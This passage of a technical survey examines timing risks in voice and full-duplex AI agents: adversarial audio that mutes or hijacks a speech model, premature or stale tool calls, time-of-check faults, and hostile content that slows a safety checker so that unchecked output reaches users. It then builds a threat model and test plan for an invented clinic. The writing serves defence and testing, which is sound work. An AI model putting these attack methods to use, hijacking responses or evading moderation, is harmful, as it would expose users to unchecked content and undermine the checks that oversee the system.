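The attack also looks hard to carry out against a service whose model is secret. Noise made for one model worked on another in only 7% to 13% of cases. MP3 compression weakened the attack, and compression in a live call might too. Cheng and colleagues warn, however, that an attacker could design the noise to account for compression. They did not test audio played through a loudspeaker. The most plausible attacker is therefore a user who uploads prepared recordings to a service that runs a known open model.

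### Muting and hijacking a full-duplex model

Because a full-duplex model never stops listening, an attacker doesn't have to wait for a turn. In *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) attacked a model similar to Moshi, using full access to its internals. They kept the added noise quiet enough that the surrounding speech should mask it for a listener.

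The model counted as muted if it was active in less than 5% of the audio frames over ten seconds. A hijack succeeded if the model gave a response the attacker had chosen.

| Version of the model | Muted | Hijacked | Hijacked in simulated rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.4% | 91.7% | 46.3% |
| Adversarial training | 17.2% | 19.4% | 9.6% |
| The proposed defence | 11.2% | 8.3% | 4.7% |

Adversarial training, the strongest existing method tested, attacks the model during training so that it learns to resist. The paper's own defence adds random noise to the incoming sound and to the model's internal representation of it, and trains the model to respond the same way with and without the noise. This made training take about 1.4 times as long, compared with 3.4 times for adversarial training, and adds no delay in use. An automatic score for speech quality fell slightly, from 3.91 to 3.82.

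The attackers in these tests knew about the defence and could adapt to it, which makes the improvement more credible. The muting result is more reliable than the hijacking result because muting can be checked by measuring sound, whereas another language model judged the hijacks. Still, about one in nine muting attempts succeeded against the defended model.

The over-the-air results are weaker evidence. Shamsaie and Modarressi simulated echoes and background noise in software instead of testing in real rooms, and they report results only for hijacking under those conditions. No one has yet tested whether a loudspeaker across the room could mute such a model. Shamsaie and Modarressi also offer a mathematical guarantee, but it covers only disturbances far weaker than any of their attacks.

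### Why live systems tolerate less delay

A live model that runs 25% too slowly keeps falling further behind, whereas a program that transcribes recordings overnight can take 25% longer and still finish before anyone needs the result. Zhang and colleagues' full-duplex model, DuplexSLA, has to finish each 160-millisecond slice of conversation before the next one is due, so they limited how many action tokens it writes per slice. If each slice took 200 milliseconds, the model would be 15 seconds behind after processing one minute of speech, unless it skipped some input.

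Long replies also delay other customers. For a server that handles one request at a time, with requests arriving at random, queueing theory gives the average wait before processing starts:

$$W = \frac{\lambda\,E[S^2]}{2\,(1-\lambda\,E[S])}$$

λ is the number of requests per second, *S* is the processing time of a request, and *E* denotes an average. Because the formula squares the processing time, a few very long replies raise the result disproportionately. The table assumes that a normal reply takes two seconds to process, that the server is normally busy 60% of the time, and that processing time is proportional to reply length. It uses the lengths Cheng and colleagues measured for LFM2.5-Audio.

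| Traffic | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Normal requests only | 1.5 s |
| One request in ten has altered audio | 10.8 s |
| The same, with replies capped at 400 tokens | 2.3 s |

Commercial servers process many requests together, so their numbers would differ, but the same limits should help. A cap on output limits the computation each reply can use, but it also cuts off some legitimate long answers. The server can also end a reply after several seconds of silence, which suits this attack because most of the padding is silent. A full-duplex model produces silence whenever it listens, so this limit should apply only within a reply. The operator can also limit each customer's share of the queue and discard requests that have waited too long. Discarding them also stops the system from carrying out a request that the user has since abandoned.

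Neither team tested such limits as defences. The limits also don't help with a muted model, because it isn't producing excessive output. To handle muting, the operator needs separate software that detects when a user has finished speaking and heard no reply, then switches to a backup system or tells the user that something has gone wrong.

### Tool calls on an unfinished sentence

Designers often have the system start work before the user has finished speaking, because waiting for a tool makes conversation feel slow. *SHANKS* (2025) gives the example of a travel assistant that searches for flights as soon as it has the destination and date, even if the user is still talking. An unnecessary search usually does little harm, but an unnecessary booking may cost hundreds of pounds, so the software needs to decide separately whether to prepare a tool call and whether to send it. The survey *Voice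 Agents* (2026) adds a third step, finding out what happened after the call was sent.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, DuplexSLA acted sooner but less accurately than a system that transcribed the speech first. It made its tool calls an average of 0.64 seconds after the relevant point in the request, compared with 2.77 seconds for the slower system, and was right in 85.6% of cases, compared with 91.3%. The accuracy gap was widest for requests that needed several actions (75.0% and 89.3%). The scoring accepted calls made up to a second before the relevant point, so the test can't show how often the model acted slightly too soon.

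In *Heard Enough to Act*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise when a request first contains everything a tool needs. They labelled that moment for each tool call in 26,694 synthetic dialogues, though the label can fall later than the true moment because their automatic checks could only delay it. Correct calls started 1.8 to 2.0 seconds sooner on average than in a system that waited for the end of the turn. Most of this gain came from a minority of calls, and the median gain was zero for one version of the model and 0.7 seconds for the other.

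At the most precise setting, 59% of the model's early tool calls came in turns that didn't need one. About two-thirds of the calls made by the system that waited were also unneeded, although it caught 89% of the turns that needed a call, compared with roughly 59% for the model that called early. Much of the problem in this test therefore lies in deciding whether to call a tool at all, which waiting doesn't fix. Neither system was accurate enough to be trusted to spend money without a further check.

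### Actions under way when the user changes course

People correct themselves mid-sentence ("to Denver, no, make that Boston"). *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) includes such corrections in 21 of its 100 scenarios and reports that self-correction remains the hardest part of the test. If the system has already sent the tool call, it must both understand the correction and stop the old action in time.

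Likewise, stopping the speech and correcting the conversation record after a barge-in does not cancel a booking request already sent to an airline. DuplexSLA writes tool calls one at a time, so it could not write a call to cancel a booking until it had finished writing the booking call. An application can avoid this by holding the finished booking call briefly before sending it, or by cancelling through a separate route.

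Hu and Wang (2026), in *RASSG*, studied how to launch calls early and still withdraw them. They call an action stale if it used a value that differs from the user's final request and passed the point at which the system could still cancel it. For a new call, that deadline is

$$b = c + \min(w,\ \ell)$$

where *c* is the launch time, *w* is how long the tool accepts cancellation and ℓ is how long it takes to finish. Their software launches a call once three successive transcriptions agree on its details. A small neural network then estimates the probability *p* that those details are wrong or about to change. At the last moment when a cancellation could still arrive in time, the software cancels if

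$$C_{\text{stale}}\,p > C_{\text{cancel}} + \beta g\,(1-p)$$

The left side is the expected loss from letting a wrong action through. The right side is the loss from cancelling plus the expected loss from discarding useful work, where *g* is the seconds of work done and β is the loss per second. Suppose the loss is 10 units for a wrong action, 1 for a cancellation, and 1 in total for discarding the two seconds of work already done. The software then cancels if *p* exceeds 18%. If the loss from a wrong action is 100 units, it cancels if *p* exceeds 2%.

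The table compares this method with two simpler rules. Each delay starts when the user finishes saying the final version of the detail, and the table includes delays only for calls that ended up correct.

| Rule | Stale actions, synthetic corrections | Delay, synthetic corrections | Stale actions, Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 | Stale actions, Audio2Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the end of the speech | 0.6% | 8.7 s | 40.0% | 52.7% |
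| Launch when two transcriptions agree | 50.0% | 4.0 s | 65.0% | 62.9% |
| Hu and Wang's method | 3.2% | 3.7 s | 57.0% | 54.7% |

On the synthetic speech, the method was nearly as safe as waiting and five seconds faster. Most of that safety came from cancellation. Without it, the same launches produced stale actions 49.9% of the time.

Results on the two public collections were much less encouraging. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the software misunderstood the whole request, which waiting or cancelling cannot fix. When Hu and Wang counted only recordings that the software eventually understood, their method reduced stale actions from 50.0% to 32.1% on Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 and from 20.1% to 3.3% on Audio2Tool. All the tools were simulated, with fixed and known cancellation times. A real airline or bank may not say how long cancellation remains possible, or may accept a cancellation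 request but process it too late.

### Outside data that changes after the check

The user's request may stay the same while the facts behind it change. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for this fault in text agents that handle banking, travel, messages and office work. They judged that 56 of their 66 tasks contained a possible time-of-check fault, in which the agent reads something and later acts as if it hadn't changed. They then tried three defences with GPT-4o:

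- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's model answers, but only 14% in the agent's own plans.
- Joining two calls into one tool cut the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 in the messaging tasks.

With all three together, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five, and the average gap fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08.

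It is also unclear how only 12% of runs could be vulnerable when 55 of the 66 plans were. The 12% may include only what the monitor caught, since 14% of 55 is about eight tasks, or 12% of 66. If so, the true rate was much higher both before and after the defences. The shorter gap is the more convincing result because it doesn't depend on detection.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed this work by testing ten open-source browser agents on five real websites and nine test pages that changed on a schedule. The changes moved or covered a button, altered a price or stock level, or made a login code or similar step expire. All ten agents failed on at least one of these types of change, and seven failed in all 14 cases.

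The other three withstood every layout change because they identify a button by its place in the page's code. Most of the others click at a position on the screen, where an advertisement may have since appeared. But all ten failed when a price changed or a code expired, because finding the right button doesn't help if there is no longer a reason to press it.

Jiang and colleagues then added a check to one agent. The check records changes to the page while the model plans its next action, and stops the action if anything relevant has changed. With ten runs per case, it reduced the share of cases in which the fault occurred from 100% to zero, and it added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. The period in which the agent was exposed to page changes fell from about ten seconds of planning to 0.13 seconds. A warning in the agent's instructions that pages may change made no difference.

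The zero means that the agent didn't take the wrong action, not that it completed the task. When the software detects a change, it stops and alerts the user, so a page with constantly changing advertisements could interrupt the agent repeatedly. The software also detects only changes that appear on the page. If a shop sells its last item but the page still shows one in stock, the check passes.

### Repairs and where researchers have tested them

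Most repairs for outdated input come from databases and operating systems. None of these studies tested one on a live voice service.

| Repair | Closest test or use |
|---|---|
| Recheck just before acting | A browser agent, on changing web pages |
| Join the check and the action | Text agents, in a simulated messaging service |
| Number each version of the request | Synthetic and recorded speech, with simulated tools |
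| Make the action reversible | Coding agents, in a sandbox |
| Ask for confirmation | Documented customer-service calls, with no test of timing |

Rechecking is the easiest defence to add, but it always leaves a short gap before the action. To close the gap, the service that holds the data has to do both the check and the action itself. For example, the assistant can send a single instruction to book a seat only if it is still free and costs no more than £200. Lilienthal and Hong's joined tools only approximate this, because they run the two calls in quick succession and another program could still change the data between them. Jiang and colleagues propose a similar feature for browsers, which would carry out a click only if the button and its surroundings still matched what the agent had seen.

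A service can use version numbers to reject updates based on outdated data. Suppose an assistant reads version 7 of a customer's order and asks to update it only if it is still version 7. If someone has edited the order in the meantime, the service rejects the update and the assistant reads the order again. Comparing only the order's values would miss an edit that was later reversed. An application can also number each version of the user's spoken request and ignore any tool call or result that belongs to an earlier version.

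Interruptions can also cause the assistant to repeat an action. If the connection fails after the assistant sends a payment, it may not receive confirmation of whether the payment went through. Many payment services accept a unique reference with each request and ignore repeats, so the assistant can safely retry with the same reference.

Reversible actions allow more time to notice a mistake. An assistant can reserve a seat before buying it, or hold an email for ten seconds before sending it. Rashidi describes a sandbox for coding agents that groups their actions into units it can undo. In its developers' own tests, the sandbox undid every unit. Such a system can restore files, but it can't recall an email that has left the sandbox.

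An assistant should ask for confirmation before it takes an action that nobody can reverse. *Voice Agents* describes one company's documented workflows, in which the assistant gets a spoken "yes" before changing an address or issuing a refund. The question should state the details that matter, and the software should tie the answer to those details, so that a "yes" to £180 doesn't authorise a charge of £240. The price may change again during the several seconds it takes to ask and answer, so the software should make the final price check after the "yes", as part of the purchase itself. If the price has risen, the assistant has to ask again.

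## Writing and testing a threat model that includes time

A threat model covers timing if it lists what happens in the system, what has to happen first, and how much time there is in between. One procedure for writing it has eight steps:

1. List the events and the clock that times each one.
2. Write each required order as a rule, such as "verdict before playback".
3. List everyone who can observe or alter the timing.
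4. For each secret, ask whether the size, delay or length of any message depends on it.
5. Compute the margin for each rule from slow cases, not averages.
6. Choose controls.
7. Test them.
8. Record the risk that remains.

The example here is an invented clinic, and its numbers are illustrative. Patients type questions on a chat page, and a telephone agent books appointments. A software company supplies both services to this clinic and 40 others and sends all their requests to one model provider through a single account.

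### Events, clocks and rules

For the telephone agent, the list of events might look like this.

| Event | Clock |
|---|---|
| The caller finishes a sentence | Telephone gateway |
| The agent reads the free appointments | Booking system |
| The model produces a chunk of the reply | Model provider |
| The checker returns its verdict | Moderation server |
| The server releases the chunk | Application server |
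| The caller hears the chunk | None, so the application estimates it |
| The caller interrupts | Telephone gateway |
| The booking system stores the booking | Booking system |

The clocks matter because they rarely agree. If the moderation server's clock is 300 milliseconds behind, a verdict that came 200 milliseconds after playback began will appear in the logs as 100 milliseconds before playback. The application server should therefore log both when the verdict arrives and when it releases the chunk, and number its log entries so the order is clear even when two events share a timestamp.

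The clinic needs three rules about order:

- Every chunk of text or audio has a verdict before the server releases it.
- After an interruption, the software cuts the conversation record before the model starts its next reply.
- The appointment is still free when the booking system stores the booking, and the caller's "yes" came after the last change to the details.

Each rule also needs a default for when the earlier event never happens. If the checker crashes, for example, the software has to do something with the chunk it is holding.

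Writing down what each rule takes for granted also helps. Frost does this for his word-pattern filter, whose guarantee assumes that nobody has tampered with the filter, all text passes through it, and the policy doesn't change during a reply. At the clinic, those assumptions become questions for the developers, such as whether any code can play audio without going through the checker.

### Who can see or change the timing

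A network observer on the patient's Wi-Fi can record the chat page's traffic. The other 40 clinics are co-tenants on the same account, so the provider may let them share a cache. Callers can interrupt the agent at any time, and so can sound from a television in the same room. Receptionists belong on the list too, although they aren't attackers, because they use the same diary as the agent and can book an appointment while the agent is still describing it.

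The clinic's main secrets are what a patient asks about and whether a named person is a patient. The topic can affect all three properties of a reply. It changes the words, and therefore the size of each chunk, and it may change the pace of generation. A standard paragraph of advice on sexual health would also make replies on that topic longer. Whether someone is a patient mostly affects delay. A prompt containing the person's name may match one in the cache, and a search of the patient records may take longer when it finds something.

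### Computing the margin

The margin for a rule is the time available minus the time the slow cases take:

$$\text{margin} = b - v_q$$

Here *b* is how far ahead of playback the agent buffers its audio, and *v*<sub>q</sub> is the delay that only a share *q* of verdicts exceed. Suppose the agent buffers 400 milliseconds and the average verdict takes 120. If one verdict in 100 takes longer than 400 milliseconds, the margin at *q* = 0.01 is zero, even though the margin calculated from the average is 280 milliseconds.

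At 1,000 calls a day with 20 chunks each, the checker handles 20,000 chunks, and 200 of its verdicts are late. Suppose one chunk in 10,000 violates policy, independently of delay, and the agent plays a chunk if its verdict hasn't arrived. The number of violations that callers hear because of late verdicts is then

$$20{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} = 0.02 \text{ per day}$$

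or about one every 50 days. Violations that the checker wrongly approves are extra.

Published measurements often don't allow this calculation. Kavumba and colleagues report only average delays for their streaming checkers. In their tightest pairing, the checker averaged 9.5 milliseconds per decision and the language model 9.8 milliseconds per token. A decision only 4% slower than average would miss the next token, and a checker that is busy 97% of the time has little chance to catch up after a slow decision. An operator needs the full distribution of delays, measured over enough traffic to include rare cases. The clinic sees about 200 one-in-100 delays a day but only two one-in-10,000 delays, so a trial of a few dozen calls would reveal almost nothing about the rarer ones.

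### How an attacker changes the calculation

The estimate of one violation every 50 days depends on violations being no more likely than other chunks to get a late verdict. Without that assumption, the formula is

$$\text{heard per day} = N \times P(\text{violation}) \times P(\text{late} \mid \text{violation})$$

where *N* is the number of chunks per day. An attacker can raise both probabilities, by asking for forbidden content and by making it slow to check. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, found that hostile content could make a model-based safety check on an AI agent take up to 148 times as long.

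Suppose an attacker makes ten calls a day to the clinic, gets the model to produce a violation in one chunk out of ten, and delays half the verdicts on those chunks. The agent then speaks 200 chunks × 0.1 × 0.5 = 10 violations a day instead of one every 50 days. Only the attacker hears them, which limits the harm. It would be worse if the calls also slowed the checker for everyone else. If 20% of all verdicts became late, other callers would hear 0.4 violations a day, or one every two and a half days.

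The two probabilities can also rise together without an attacker. For example, an unusual medical question may be harder to answer safely and slower to check. The 50-day figure therefore helps with planning capacity for ordinary days, but is of little use for assessing security.

### Choosing controls

A time limit on the checker does not remove the problem. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the system must still either let the action through when time runs out or block it, which denies service to legitimate users. The clinic chooses to hold the audio. If late verdicts are independent, the share of calls with at least one pause is

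$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

Most of these pauses should be short. After one second, the agent plays a prerecorded "One moment, please", and after five seconds, it transfers the caller to a receptionist.

For bookings, suppose a free appointment at a busy time lasts ten minutes on average before someone takes it, and the agent spends eight seconds reading out the details and waiting for a "yes". The chance that someone else takes the appointment in those eight seconds is about 1.3%, or about four conflicts a day at 300 bookings a day. If the agent checked again just before booking, it would still cause a double booking about once a month, even if the gap between the check and the booking were only the 0.07 seconds that Lilienthal and Hong achieved by joining two tool calls. The clinic therefore has the booking system check and store the appointment in one step, which prevents double bookings,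 although about four callers a day still have to choose another time.

The resulting threat model has one row for each risk.

| Risk | Who can cause or exploit it | Rule | Control | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network observer | Anyone on the patient's network | Size and timing don't depend on the topic | Fixed-size chunks at a fixed rate, ending at a preset duration | The preset duration, and the fact that someone used the page |
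| Co-tenant | Other clinics, other patients | One customer's text never speeds up another's reply | A provider account for each clinic, and no caching of patients' details | Slower replies, because the server reuses less work |
| Late moderation | Callers, or anyone who can slow the checker | Verdict before release | Hold each chunk, then play a recorded phrase, then transfer the call | Pauses in about 18% of calls, and violations the checker misses |
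| Barge-in | Callers, or noise in the room | Cut the record before the next reply | Stop, flush and truncate, with the cut slightly early | The agent sometimes repeats a few words |
| Outdated bookings | Receptionists, other callers | Still free when stored, and confirmed after the last change | Check and book in one step, with a unique reference for each request | About four callers a day have to choose again |

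### Testing with delays and forced orders

The simplest test for an ordering fault is to delay one event and see whether the rule still holds. *CSnake* (2025), a tool for finding failures that spread through a system, repeats each delay at seven lengths between 100 milliseconds and 8 seconds. The range matters because a long delay may trigger a timeout and a safe fallback, while a shorter one can break the rule without triggering the timeout. Applying seven delays to each of the clinic's eight events takes 56 runs, which a team can automate.

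Where the delay is added also affects how often a test exposes a race condition. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a programming textbook, describes a shared counter that loses updates when two parts of a program change it at once. A delay between reading the counter and writing it back makes the losses much more common, while adding print statements can make them almost disappear. Extra logging can hide a race condition in the same way, so the clinic should test with the logging it uses in production.

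Random testing is a poor way to find narrow timing gaps. If a fault appears only when the caller interrupts during a particular two milliseconds of a ten-second reply, a random interruption has a one in 5,000 chance of finding it. The team would need about 15,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Concurrency testers therefore often control the order of events directly, as *REINS* (2026) does for a program's threads.

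At the clinic, a reply has four steps (produce, check, release, play), and an interruption has four (detect, cancel, flush, truncate). If each sequence keeps its own order, the number of ways to combine them is

$$\binom{8}{4} = 70$$

The team can force all of those orders. With ten steps in each sequence there would be 184,756 orders, so testers usually start with the ones that switch between the sequences only a few times.

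The team should also cancel at every event by hanging up, closing the chat page or dropping the connection. After each cancellation, it should check for audio still playing, text released without a verdict, and bookings nobody confirmed.

For voice agents, these tests work best when the system's state triggers each interruption, rather than a fixed delay. The simulator in *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) times interruptions by the state of the tool call and how much audio has played. A tester can then interrupt after the agent sends a booking but before the booking system replies, whether the reply takes half a second or five seconds. The tester also needs to know whether the agent resumes the task correctly, and *IHBench* (2026) tests whether voice agents can return to a structured workflow after an interruption.

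Real calls are also messier than tests that force events into a chosen order. In one simulated shop call from *τ-Voice* (2026), the user interrupted eight times, the connection lost 12 short pieces of audio, and there were three bursts of background noise. The agent talked over the user five times and twice failed to respond. Simulated calls like this one complement forced-order tests because they can reveal combinations nobody thought to list.

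To test bookings, two callers ask for the same appointment, and both agents read the diary before either books. *S-Bus* (2026) describes this kind of race, in which two agents read the same version of shared data and both save changes based on it without reading it again. Its software rejects the later change, and testing found no corrupted data in 884,110 saved changes. However, its formal guarantee covers only the reads that the software can observe, so if the clinic's agent relies on an appointment it mentioned earlier in the call, the booking system itself has to check the appointment.

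### Testing against an observer who adapts

To test the chat page's defences, the team records packets at the patient's end with every defence turned on. It then trains a classifier on those recordings and tests it on replies to questions that were not in the training set. A classifier trained on undefended traffic would be a weak test, because a real observer can use the chat page to collect defended examples.

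Pouryousef and colleagues removed one group of measurements at a time and retrained their model-identifying classifier on the rest. Accuracy was 95.7% with all the measurements, 95.7% without timing, 95.8% without packet sizes, and 86.3% without bursts. The remaining measurements carried much of the same information, so hiding one group would do little against an observer who retrains.

Rewording the prompts also reduced accuracy in the tests, but the classifier had learned its fingerprints under a fixed configuration. An observer who trained a classifier on reworded prompts might get better accuracy.

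For the clinic, half the test replies could be about sexual health and half about other subjects, so guessing scores 50%. The team might decide the true accuracy must be below 55%. With 2,000 test replies, each to a different question, the 95% margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points, so a measured accuracy of 52.8% or less passes.

Accuracy alone isn't enough, because a classifier could score 55% by recognising one sensitive conversation in ten with certainty and calling all the rest ordinary. The team should also look at the 100 replies that the classifier most confidently labels as sensitive. With no leak, about 50 of these would actually be sensitive, and more than 60 would be suspicious. Even a pass doesn't rule out a small leak that adds up over repeated visits by the same patient.

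### Pass criteria and false passes

| Risk | Pass criterion | How the test can pass falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Network observer | Retrained classifier scores 52.8% or less, with at most 60 sensitive replies in its top 100 | The classifier trained on undefended traffic, or the team recorded packets before the last server removed the padding |
| Co-tenant | Guesses from the first probe of each of 2,000 fresh prompts are right 52.8% of the time or less, and no response reports cached tokens from another customer | The server was busy, or the "victim" prompt never reached the cache |
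| Late moderation | No chunk leaves without a verdict in any delayed, cancelled or crashed run | The test measured average delay, or used a different moderation mode from production |
| Barge-in | In all 70 orders, the record contains no word missing from a recording of what the caller heard | The interruption came before the agent spoke or after it had finished |
| Outdated bookings | Every forced race produces exactly one booking, with a matching "yes" | The two requests never overlapped, or the simulated diary answered instantly |

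A single failure on the ordering rules fails the test. Frost applies a similar standard to his filter, counting any crash, timeout or missing response as a failure of the whole run. The known violations in his tests also matter, because thousands of random cases would prove little if none of them matched the filter's rules.

The best protection against false passes is to turn each control off and confirm that the test then fails. If the classifier can't recognise topics in unprotected traffic, its failure on protected traffic isn't evidence that the protection works. Likewise, if two requests for the same appointment don't cause a double booking when the check is off, the test probably isn't producing the race.

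An interruption test must also confirm that the interruption happened. *DuplexAct-Bench* (2026), which covers 12 full-duplex systems, scores only user interruptions that occurred while the agent was speaking. *DuplexAct* (2026) plays the same prerecorded interruption to every model and times it by following the model's speech. The clinic could copy both methods, but it should keep the trials where the agent wasn't speaking and test them separately, because an interruption just before the agent speaks can cause a different fault.

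Simulators can hide delays by design. In *DuplexWorld* (2026), time advances in steps of 200 milliseconds, a slow model never changes when an event happens, and the result of a tool call arrives at the next step. This makes comparisons between models fair. But an agent that passed in this simulator could still fail at the clinic, where the booking system might take six seconds to answer while the caller changes their mind.

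A bug tracker that lists no timing faults is also weak evidence that a system has none. *A Comprehensive Study of Implementation Bugs in Multi-modal Agents* (Li, Bu and colleagues, 2026) examined 158 bugs in 34 agents that work with images, sound or other non-text input, and traced only one to concurrency. Such faults may be rare, but users often can't reproduce them or may report only the symptom. Some bugs that the study attributes to other causes also involved objects that changed while the agent was working.

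Li and colleagues also describe a fault that the clinic's tests should include, in which an agent checks the result of an action before the action has taken full effect. If the telephone agent reads the diary too soon after booking, the appointment may still appear free, and the agent may try to book it again.

### When delay is the greater harm

Some controls add delays, which can be dangerous in a clinic. If a caller describes chest pain, the agent should immediately tell them to call an ambulance. The clinic can approve and record that message in advance, so it doesn't need a verdict during the call. On the chat page, an immediate emergency message might stand out to a network observer if it bypasses the fixed schedule. The clinic leaves that leak in place because delaying the message to protect the patient's privacy would be wrong.

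In other cases, the choice depends on how the control adds delay. Suppose the clinic wanted only one verdict in 1,000 to be late, and this required a buffer of 1.5 seconds instead of 0.4. With ten turns per call, callers would spend an extra 11,000 seconds a day in silence, or about three hours. If the agent still played chunks whose verdicts were late, the longer buffer would prevent about one violation every 56 days on ordinary traffic, so callers would wait a combined 170 hours for each violation prevented. Holding only the late chunks adds much less delay. If the 200 late verdicts each add half a second, callers wait a total of 100 seconds a day and hear no chunk before its verdict.

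Even a short pause may lead a caller to say "Hello?", which the software treats as an interruption, or to hang up without booking. The team could reasonably approve a fixed list of low-risk phrases in advance, such as the clinic's opening hours, and skip the live check for those. It could also drop the spoken confirmation for booking a routine appointment, which the patient can easily cancel, but keep it for cancelling an appointment, because someone else may take the freed time.

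A fair objection to letting the clinic decide which risks to accept is that the clinic benefits from faster calls, while a leak harms patients, who can't detect it. The record of each accepted risk should therefore state who could be harmed, the estimated rate, whether an attacker could raise that rate, and who approved the risk. It should also list the changes that require a new test, including a new model, provider, buffer size or type of connection, because any of these can change the timing even if the clinic's own software stays the same.
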